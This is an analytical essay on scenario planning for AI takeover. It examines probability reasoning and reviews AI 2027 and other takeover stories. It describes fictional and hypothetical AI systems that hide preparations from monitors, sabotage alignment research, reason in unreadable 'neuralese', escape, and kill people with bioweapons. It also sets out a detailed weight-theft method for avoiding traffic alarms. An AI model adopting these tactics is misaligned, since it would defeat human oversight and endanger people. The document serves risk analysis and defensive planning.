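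A more practical objection is that researchers can hardly assign half of a company's executives to a scenario exercise and stop them from talking to the other half. This is why so many of the participants have been students. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that no experiment on scenario planning has combined a random sample of the right people with random assignment to groups, and that perhaps none will. They would settle for experiments on real exercises in one company after another, to see which effects recur. Researchers could also assign whole offices instead of individuals, which would reduce contact between the groups.

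Results may also fail to carry over from one company to the next. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that nobody should expect exact repetition when the people and the setting differ, but that a genuine effect should appear more often than not. Without that last condition, a defender of scenarios could blame every failure on the setting, and no experiment could count against the method. Derbyshire and colleagues do count failures. Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by making unlikely combinations of events seem more likely, but Phadnis and colleagues did not find this effect, and neither did Derbyshire's team in an experiment similar to Schoemaker's.

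Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, ask how scenario planning works and in what conditions, rather than whether it works. They borrow the example of security cameras in a car park, which might reduce theft because thieves fear being caught or because drivers remember to lock their cars. Someone who knows which explanation is right can tell where cameras are worth installing. The approach could explain why scenarios changed minds in one company and not in another, but researchers still have to establish that the scenarios changed minds.

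Both groups judge scenario planning mainly by whether it changes how managers think. That is a reasonable first test, since a plan that changes nobody's mind will not change what a company does. But a well-told story about a threat that isn't real would also change how managers think.

### Events that have never happened

Measuring results is especially hard when the event is rare. Suppose a disaster strikes one company in a hundred each year, and researchers follow 100 companies that use scenarios and 100 that don't for ten years. They would expect about ten disasters among the companies that don't use scenarios. If scenarios prevented half of all disasters, there would be about five among the companies that do. But even if scenarios did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more between the groups roughly three times in ten.

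An AI takeover is an even harder case because it would happen to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. If it never happens, that alone won't show whether planning prevented it or it was never going to happen. So there is no evidence that scenario planning makes a takeover less likely, and there could hardly be any. For the same reason, sceptics can't show that planning doesn't help.

Other findings carry over more easily, but with some risk, because none of these studies concerned AI. The freight experts shifted their judgements towards whatever suited the scenario they had been given. Officials who read a single takeover story will probably become keener on the measures that would have helped in that story, whether or not it is a good guide. Reading several contrasting stories may make them prefer options that they can change later, or that would still work in bad futures. Whether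 those options are worth their cost depends on how likely and how serious the danger is.

Researchers can still test whether scenario exercises have some intermediate effects, such as faster responses to a failure. An AI company with 20 teams could randomly choose ten for an exercise about a model that copies itself to outside computers. Six months later, it could run the same surprise drill for all 20, using a different kind of failure, and time how long each team took to find someone with the authority to shut the model down. If the ten trained teams were no faster, the company would have good reason to doubt that the exercise had prepared them for a more serious failure.

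## Does added detail make a scenario less credible or more useful?

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, yet readers often find the longer version more convincing. Detail can make a story more useful, because a company can't rehearse its response to a scenario as vague as "something goes wrong with the AI".

### What each step costs

By the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one:

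P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The family might miss its plane with or without a broken-down lorry blocking the bridge, so missing the plane is at least as likely as both events happening together. This is true whether or not the two events are connected.

To find the probability of a longer story, we multiply the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before. The probability of the whole story is then

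0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A reader could find every step convincing and still expect the story to go wrong somewhere about nine times in ten. If each step were 95 per cent likely, the whole story would come to 60 per cent, and at 60 per cent per step it would come to 0.6 per cent. So two readers who differ only moderately about each step can differ enormously about the story.

Critics can also misuse this arithmetic. An AI system is unlikely to copy itself to outside computers on an ordinary day, but it is much more likely to do so if it already has hidden aims and nobody is watching it. A critic who forgets these earlier steps will set the probability of copying too low. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 99 per cent, so a critic can lower the total by dividing the story into more steps. Five steps at 80 per cent each give a total of 33 per cent.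 If the critic splits each step in two and gives every half 80 per cent, the total falls to 11 per cent, although the story hasn't changed and each half should have had about 89 per cent.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Even professional forecasters can rate a story as more likely than one of its own parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates.

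The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The longer story can't be more likely, but the forecasters who read it gave a figure more than three times as high. Estimates for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption also rose, from an average of 0.22 per cent for the fall alone to 0.36 per cent when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

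Different people answered the two versions, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a danger they had overlooked, in which case their higher estimate was reasonable and the other group's was too low. Even then, the estimates depended heavily on whether the forecasters had been given a story.

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but 58 per cent chose it. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with a different, unrelated man being over 55, only 29 per cent of a new group made the mistake. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks,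 which made the two facts feel like one explanation. People also made far fewer mistakes of this kind when they estimated a number of people instead of a probability.

Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the finding included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did so. The added motive rules out killings from revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Explaining why an AI wants to seize control may help readers understand the danger, but it will probably also make them overestimate how likely that particular story is.

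### Judging by what is easy to imagine

One explanation for these mistakes is the simulation heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky describe in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981). People imagine how events could unfold, and the more easily they can imagine reaching an outcome, the more likely they judge it to be.

People use the same shortcut when they look back. In one example, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive 30 minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before he arrived. Both men expected to miss their flights and did, yet 96 per cent of the students asked thought Mr Tees would be more upset. It is easier to imagine how he could have saved five minutes than how Mr Crane could have saved thirty.

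Kahneman and Tversky suggest that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on its number of steps. If so, readers will be too hard on short stories with a doubtful step. A story with two steps at 50 per cent each has a 25 per cent chance, while one with ten steps at 80 per cent each has about an 11 per cent chance, but many readers would probably prefer the longer story because no single step looks doubtful. Kahneman and Tversky based their suggestion on informal observation and offered the biases that might follow from it as hypotheses that needed research.

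One of these biases is towards stories whose turning points are dramatic events, which leads people to underestimate slow change. This matters for AI because some writers now describe a gradual loss of human control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts these accounts with the usual stories, in which AI systems seize control rapidly, and judges the gradual forecasts rather unlikely because of what they omit. That criticism may be fair for those particular accounts. But a reader who finds slow takeover less believable should check whether the mechanism is really weaker or the story just lacks a dramatic event.

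The same shortcut can make people too confident in a safety plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working. Success is likely at each step, but the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The planner can easily picture the single path on which everything works, but the failures are harder to picture because they are spread over many paths that each look unlikely.

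### One story and a class of outcomes

A critic who uses the conjunction rule to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a takeover story estimates the chance of that story alone. Takeover could also happen in other ways, so the result is only a minimum for the overall chance of takeover.

Suppose there are ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 3 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance that at least one does. A sceptic could correctly judge each of the ten stories very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the danger.

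Reidar Bratvold, a professor of decision analysis whose criticism appears in *Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios*, thinks scenario work encourages people to overestimate the likelihood of the few stories that come to mind and underestimate the chance of an event "occurring one way or another". An author can reduce the problem by writing about several routes to the same outcome. For example, the essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and considers various ways this could have happened.

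*The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a commentary on the best-known takeover story, accepts that the story as a whole is unlikely but finds each of its basic elements plausible. It treats a delay of twenty years as a small correction. That is reasonable when asking whether something similar could eventually happen, but the date matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do next year.

### Routes that fail together

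The ten routes add up to 26 per cent only if they are independent. Suppose that every one of them requires the AI to hide its preparations from the people monitoring it, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it could. If it could, each route has a 30 per cent chance of success, and if it couldn't, none of them works. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, since 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

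0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.097

or a little under 10 per cent. An eleventh route that also depends on hiding would barely change this, and a thousand more could not push it above 10 per cent. A reader who doubts the shared assumption has no reason to be impressed by the length of the list.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains two routes with this structure. In the first, AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives (with probability p₁), takes over (p₂), and has aims that conflict with ours (p₃). In the second, it arrives, takes over and has compatible aims, but people cannot correct it (p₄). The total probability of disaster is

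p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If p₃ and p₄ are both 50 per cent, adding the second route makes disaster 1.5 times as likely. But both routes include p₁ and p₂, so the total probability can never exceed p₁p₂. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1 per cent will get a total below 1 per cent whatever they think about the AI's aims.

Sometimes the alternatives support a single step instead of the whole story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes many advantages that AI could have over human scientists and engineers, including speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them would be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. If that is right, it makes this one step much harder to doubt, but it does not show that the AI would have harmful aims or that nobody could stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How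 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of people to intervene and the failure to recover afterwards each need their own evidence.

People who defend against takeover can make the same mistake about independence. If three safety checks each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand will get past all three. If all three rely on the same AI model to read the same records, they may miss the same attacks, and the figure could be as high as one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks that share a model, data source or mistaken assumption can fail together, so having many of them offers little reassurance.

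Any list of routes to takeover probably leaves some out, since burglars and hackers regularly use methods that nobody had written down. But a defender of takeover stories can claim any number of unlisted routes without describing them. Adding a hundred independent routes at 3 per cent each would raise the total probability from 26 to 96 per cent. It is also not always clear which routes are separate, since five versions of the same deceptive email are closer to one route than to five.

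Giving all the unlisted routes a single combined probability, and explaining where it came from, would be more honest. A company might find that a third of its past security failures involved methods missing from its list of threats. Since the listed methods would then account for only two-thirds of the failures, the company should expect about one and a half times as many failures as the list alone suggests. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the figure for takeover would be a guess, but critics could at least see how much of the total depended on it.

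### "It would find another way"

Arguments about AI takeover often stall over specifics, because a critic can reject every proposed method of attack and someone who thinks takeover is plausible can always reply that a superintelligence would find another.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes one such disagreement, between the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks arguments for existential risk have no testable content, and Yudkowsky, who offers a specific scenario of AI escaping. Two premises in the analysis differ in how easily they can be tested. One is that companies train current AI systems on computers connected to the internet, which anyone with access to a company could check. The other is that security systems have human and technical holes that "a sufficiently intelligent AI" could exploit. If "sufficiently" means "as intelligent as it takes", no failed attempt could count against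 the premise.

The defender's reply, that an AI blocked on one path would find another, sometimes has merit. Most people who play chess against a grandmaster can safely predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict her moves. If they find a defence against one attack, she will find another. But this prediction rests on thousands of recorded games, and the rules limit what she can do. Superior ability also doesn't make up for every shortage of pieces. Without her queen and both rooks, she might well lose to a good club player.

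A takeover story needs similar limits. Its author could state what the AI can and cannot do. For example, it might find software flaws ten times as fast as the best human team but be unable to break sound encryption or persuade everyone it talks to. The author could also state what the AI needs, perhaps 2,000 advanced chips and the money to rent them, and how long it must keep them before people can no longer shut it down, perhaps six weeks. Finally, the story should identify points where somebody could intervene, such as when a cloud company checks a new customer's identity or an engineer compares two sets of records.

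Suppose a critic now proposes stricter identity checks. The defender can still answer that the AI would use stolen accounts, but to fit the story's limits, there must be enough of them to rent 2,000 chips for six weeks without anyone noticing. A cloud company could hire skilled testers to attempt that. If the company caught them within two days every time, the route would look much weaker. The defender might reply that the AI would be more skilled than the testers. That could be true, but it would be a new and more demanding claim, and the defender should say how much more skilled the AI would have to be.

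Such tests cannot settle what a superintelligence could do, because the testers are human. They are more informative about the early part of a story, when the AI is usually not far beyond human ability and has few resources. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that researchers can study the intermediate steps without observing the final catastrophe. Critics should also accept that a test could prove them wrong. Someone who expects the identity checks to work should be willing to change their mind if the testers keep the chips for six weeks.

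Detail that states a limit also reduces a scenario's credibility less than detail that specifies an event. "The AI rents chips from a company in Ohio on a Tuesday" commits the author to one version of events. "The AI needs at least 2,000 chips for six weeks" could still be wrong, but it covers every version in which the AI rents, steals or buys them, and it gives a planner something to look for.

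### Plausibility, probability or weight of evidence?

Even with limits and tests, it is still an open question whether an author should assign a probability to a takeover story. Most of Wack's successors would refuse. Millett traces how this became the standard view among scenario planners. Ian Wilson, who had used probabilities at General Electric, gave them up after joining the consultancy SRI International and working closely with Shell's planners. Peter Schwartz learned the method at SRI and Shell, helped found the Global Business Network in 1988, and wrote the book that most practitioners came to rely on. Napier Collyns, another Shell veteran, recalled Wack calling any form of mechanical extrapolation, modelling or probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

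The experiment in Istanbul gives this school some support. Those forecasters did attach probabilities to a story, and the story distorted the numbers. But plausibility has a weakness that probability does not. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) asks for evidence that a scenario could occur, but a story can pass that test at every step and still be extremely unlikely as a whole. There is no equivalent of the conjunction rule for plausibility, so an author who adds another plausible step pays no penalty for it. (Wack did use the rule informally when he told Shell's managers that their preferred future needed three miracles.)

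Some energy researchers object more strongly to detailed scenarios. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, notes that emissions are harder to predict further ahead because economies, politics and technology all change. He and David Keith argue that past projections of energy use have been systematically overconfident, and that detailed stories without probabilities are likely to make the overconfidence worse. As a story gains detail, it seems more probable, and other routes to the same result become harder to imagine. If they are right, four vivid stories may leave a manager with too narrow a view of the future, which is the opposite of what Wack intended.

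Scenario planners can use probabilities without asking people how likely a story feels. At the research organisation Battelle, Millett's teams listed up to 24 factors, gave each one two to four possible outcomes, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judged how each outcome would affect the others. In a study of AI, for instance, they might decide that a serious accident would make strict regulation more likely. A computer program adjusted the probabilities accordingly and grouped the outcomes that tended to occur together into scenarios. Because the experts make their judgements before the scenarios exist, a good story is less likely to inflate the probabilities, but the results still depend on the experts' guesses.

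Derbyshire and colleagues propose grading the weight of evidence instead, an idea they take from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Weight measures how complete the relevant evidence is, regardless of which conclusion it supports. The woman who bet on tennis gave each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, but her evidence about the first match had the most weight. New evidence can reduce the weight if it shows that we know less than we thought.

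In one scenario-planning method, planners assess how much conclusive evidence they have about each important factor, what gaps they can identify, and how much room there is for developments nobody has imagined. They then build their scenarios around the two factors with the least complete evidence. For AI, evidence about the supply of advanced chips would probably be fairly complete, since companies publish sales and factories take years to build. Evidence about the aims of a superintelligence might be the least complete. Planners using this method would therefore include a takeover scenario even if most of them thought it improbable, which is useful if they would otherwise ignore it.

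But weight can't replace probability. Derbyshire and colleagues quote Keynes's remark that it would be foolish to attach great weight to very uncertain matters when forming expectations, but they deliberately depart from it to stop managers from simply extending the present into the future. Their grades are also rough comparisons that a team has to settle by debate. An official can conclude from a low grade that there is a lot left to learn about takeover, which may justify spending on research, but not whether takeover deserves more of the budget than pandemics.

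*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* recommends combining plausibility and probability in different ways instead of choosing between them. For takeover stories, that could mean judging whether each story's steps are plausible, estimating a rough probability of takeover by any route, and stating how complete the evidence for that estimate is. Given the Istanbul result, it would be sensible to ask officials for the probability both before and after they read the story. If their second figure is much higher, they should be able to point to a route or fact they had missed.

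## Are AI 2027 and other takeover stories forecasts or scenarios?

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story also meant as a prediction. It describes, mostly month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and then, in one of its two endings, everything else. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy", though they add that it shows only one of many possible futures. It is worth judging as both a story and a prediction, because a story can get its dates wrong and still help someone plan.

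### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had the overall vision for AI 2027. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, wrote the first draft in 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advises on AI policy, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

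*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the project as the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In that story, AI models reasoned in written steps, companies spent more computing power on each answer, governments restricted exports of AI chips, and training runs cost $100 million. All of this came true, though Kokotajlo wrote the story more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He also expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful, but one of AI 2027's authors, quoted on the AI blog Second Thoughts, acknowledges that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". The 2021 story stopped in 2026, before AI surpassed people, so its record is little evidence of whether Kokotajlo can foresee what happens after that.

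For AI 2027, the authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote that period, continuing this way until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented on drafts. AI 2027 also has research supplements on computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, when AI would match the best human programmers, and how fast AI would progress after that.

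Some of the supplements came after the story they appear to support, as Lifland explains in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The authors finished most of the computing forecast early and copied its figures into the story. They finished the forecasts of timing and speed late, when moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these mainly explain the authors' reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when the project began, meaning that he thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before then as after.

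### From coding assistants to a committee vote

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AI agents help it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster. By January 2027, a new model, Agent-2, has tripled the original pace. China steals Agent-2 in February. In March, Agent-3 can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, make a year's progress on algorithms every week.

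Agent-4 has aims that OpenBrain did not intend. The company trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow fields, so it learned to appear honest everywhere else. Nobody can read its reasoning, because since the spring OpenBrain's models have reasoned in long strings of numbers, which *AI 2027* calls "neuralese", instead of English. Then researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment work, as if it had been sabotaging that work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese company is two months behind. In October a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

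The two endings diverge at this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. AI-run factories build robots, which build more factories. The American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal at humanity's expense, and in mid-2030 the AI that replaces them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

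In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds a weaker model that reasons in English, followed by progressively stronger ones. People keep control, although a small group ends up with much of it.

Lifland and his coauthors thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. Lifland says they wrote the slowdown ending mainly because they wanted to see what success would require and because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a version in which researchers had longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not make the politics realistic. They do not recommend the slowdown as a plan, and made their recommendation in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan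 A*.

### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later?

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the events it describes, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI as good as the best human programmers was 2030. They added a note about this to the site in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and less in each later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2028 is only 45 per cent, so the median falls in 2029. This forecaster could honestly name 2027 as the best guess and still expect it to pass without AGI.

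Lifland points out that a story made only of best guesses also has a flaw, because it will contain too few surprises. If a shocking event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland says the team tried to correct for this and probably didn't go far enough.

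The AI 2027 team chose to make the story as plausible as they could at the level of detail they wanted. They wrote what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AI's aims would differ from ours, but knew they were probably wrong on finer points. Lifland recalls giving the particular aims they chose for the AI a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. AI 2027 is therefore a predictive scenario, as Börjeson and colleagues use the term. It contains many forecasts that readers can score, but a critic who points out one unlikely detail is only repeating what the team already conceded.

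### A critique of the timeline model

AI 2027's supplement on timing contains a computer model that predicts when AI will match the best human programmers. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) objected to the model's assumptions and its poor fit to past data in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The model starts from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. That length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

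4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

So within 40 months AI could complete a task of any length, including one that would take a person a million years.

How good AI is today also matters surprisingly little on such a curve. For an AI that can manage 15-minute tasks to manage a month's work, or about 167 hours, its task length must double 9.4 times, which takes 25 months on this curve. An AI that could only manage one-second tasks, 900 times shorter, would get there less than 10 months later. If every doubling took four months, the gap would be 39 months.

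Steady doubling would always leave a limit on the length of task an AI can do, so it would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time, or that the acceleration has already begun. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response to titotal, describes an earlier trial of the model in which the chance of such growth was set to roughly zero because the curve already looked suspicious.

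Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared, and released an improved model. titotal thought the new model dealt with some of the objections but that most still applied. Lifland continued to defend the model as the least bad available and as a way for other people to see the authors' reasoning and build on it. titotal wanted a model to have strong justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone based decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but considers some of its demands for a close fit excessive.

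titotal seems to have been right about the curve. But because Kokotajlo's date came before the model, the critique weakens the published case for 2027 more than it weakens the judgement behind it. A reader who accepts the critique is left with the intuition of someone who has a good record, and has no way to check how he reached it. In July 2025, the authors moved the model's median back by a year and a half. That December, they also corrected a graph on the site because they had made a mistake in generating its curve.

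### Scoring the early predictions

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of their story with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction. If the world took twelve months to reach a point that the story reached in nine, for example, the pace would be 75 per cent. The overall estimate is about 65 per cent. The mean pace across the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of those predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories instead.

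That average combined very different results. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction, while AI's speed-up of AI research was at only 17 per cent. The second figure matters far more, because the whole plot depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The speed-up figure was low partly because the authors now think AI was helping researchers less at the starting point, April 2025, than they had assumed.

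In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The story correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automating coding, and was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. It was wrong about Chinese politics. In the story, China brings its AI research under state control in mid-2026 and starts to gather its best researchers around one company, but the team saw no sign of this. The story also gave OpenBrain better security than Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already found the race between American companies much closer than they expected, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

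A figure like "75 per cent of the pace" works well for quantities that grow, but it can't show whether a yes-or-no prediction, such as China taking control of its AI companies, was wrong. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

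The claims that matter most for takeover are the hardest to score. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the team could grade benchmarks and revenue strictly, but that nobody can grade the statement that a model was aligned until something goes wrong. The decisive vote in AI 2027 comes in October 2027, so nothing up to late 2026 could confirm or refute what the story says happens after the vote.

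### The forecast moves back to 2027

The authors' dates moved away from 2027 and then back toward it. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median was mid-2028.

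METR then spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

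All the forecasters on the AI 2027 team now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the story, OpenBrain reaches it in August 2027.

Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the story. A rougher calculation gives a smaller lead. In the story, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast, since (1 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.7. OpenBrain reaches that rate around the start of 2027. On either calculation, the prediction with the worst score in February was one of the better ones by November.

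The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

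As a forecast, AI 2027 has done well on the speed of AI research and badly on Chinese politics. Its authors lost confidence in their date for about a year and then regained it within weeks, which is a reason not to build a plan around their current date.

### As a tool for planning

A scenario planner would find a lot missing from AI 2027. The story branches only once, at the vote, and both endings reach superintelligence within months of it. Progress never stalls in either ending, so it has no surprise-free scenario like the ones that CFG and the Government Office for Science included.

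AI 2027 also has no particular user. Wack wrote for managers who had to decide whether to build refineries, and he could see whether they built them. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped to start a broad public conversation and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves readers to work out which of their decisions the story is relevant to.

AI 2027 is unusually specific about how things happen. It describes the theft of the AI model Agent-2, for example, in enough detail for a security team to rehearse. The thieves use an insider's password to copy the model from about 25 servers at once. Each server sends out about 4 per cent of it, slowly enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic, and the operation takes less than two hours. An AI company could check whether its own alarms would detect such a theft.

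The story is also useful to regulators. In it, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the British government before deploying them, but the agreement counts only release to outsiders as deployment. OpenBrain uses its most dangerous models internally for months without the government knowing about them. An official can check existing agreements for the same gap and ask for different wording, whether or not they find the story's date plausible.

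AI 2027 also identifies at least one assumption whose failure would change the story's conclusion as well as its details. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice bad aims much more easily, and AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A company deciding whether to replace English reasoning with neuralese is therefore making one of the story's most important choices, months before the vote. The layout partly hides this, because readers can choose an ending only in October, when Agent-4 already runs much of the company.

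Planners can use the dated figures as signposts to judge how fast the world is moving along the path, but not which ending it is heading for. To judge that, they would need signposts that are more common before one ending than the other, such as companies still letting outside researchers test their most capable models.

### Three other takeover stories

Other takeover stories have quite different aims. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the oldest of the three compared here. It describes two ways people could lose control, without dates, invented companies or named AI systems. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime, and gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they want. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence because doing so helped them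 score well. They behave usefully until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, makes many of them fail together. Christiano thought both were more likely than a single malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, a company called OpenEye builds a model called U3, which escapes human control and eventually uses war and disease against humanity. Clymer wanted to describe one of the worst futures he still found plausible. He says the story is not a prediction, and that he does not expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control.

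Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it. Sable spreads a disease that makes people depend on AI for cures, and this dependence gives Sable more computing power and freedom.

| Story | Dates | Level of detail | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Failure Looks Like* | None | Two general mechanisms | To correct the usual picture of AI catastrophe |
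| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | About two years | Invented company, model and events | To show a plausible worst case |
| The Sable story | No firm date | Invented company, model and events | To illustrate an argument made elsewhere |
| AI 2027 | Mostly monthly to the end of 2027, then yearly | Invented companies, with figures for computing power, revenue and research speed | To predict |

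Only AI 2027 is a forecast in the strict sense. Two years passing without a takeover would not count against Clymer's story. Christiano's essay is harder to classify. Nobody can check it against dates, but it claims that certain things tend to happen, and researchers can look for them. If widely used AI systems almost never exploited the gap between a measure and its purpose, his first mechanism would look much weaker. But the essay would be of little use for a rehearsal, because it contains no event for anyone to respond to.

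### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027, and readers have compared the two ever since. They object mainly that people in takeover stories give AI too much power too readily. They argue that in practice a system has to prove reliable on small decisions before anyone trusts it with large ones, and that serious faults should show up along the way. They also think AI research will run into limits, because many discoveries depend on slow experiments in the real world.

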